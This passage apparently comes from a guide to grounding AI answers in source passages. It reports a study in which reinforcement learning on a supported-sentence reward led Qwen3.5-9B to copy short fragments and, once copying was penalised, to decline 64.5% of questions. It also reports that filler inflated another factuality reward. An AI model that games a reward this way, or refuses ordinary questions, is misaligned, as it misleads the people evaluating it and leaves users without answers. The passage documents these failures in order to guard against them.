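Training can unintentionally produce the same behaviour. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer's score was the share of its sentences that a checker found supported by the passages. They also tried penalising copying.

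| Training | Supported sentences | Words per answer | Answers that declined | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Rewarded for supported sentences | 98.9% | 14 | 0% | 27.6% |
| Same reward, with a copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

By this measure, the unsupported share fell from 12.9% to 1.1%, but the answers became much less useful. The model had learned to copy short pieces of the passages and write little else. The penalty reduced copying, but the model then declined most questions. A reward can also encourage padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that irrelevant filler increased a reward that rises with the number of supported claims.

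To fix this, Pham and colleagues reward a sentence only if the passages support it, the model wrote it in its own words, and it adds something that wasn't in the question. Across four models and five question sets, this typically cut the error rate in self-written sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones. A compliance tool may need a different rule on copying, because quoting a provision exactly is often the safest way to state it. The firm could allow quotations but require an explanation of how they apply.

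Adjusting prompts to raise a grounding score can have the same effect. A firm should therefore keep a second checker, preferably from another model family, that engineers never use for tuning. It should also track answer length, refusals and the share of test questions answered correctly. If the confabulation rate falls while answers get much shorter, someone should read a sample of the answers before the firm reports an improvement.
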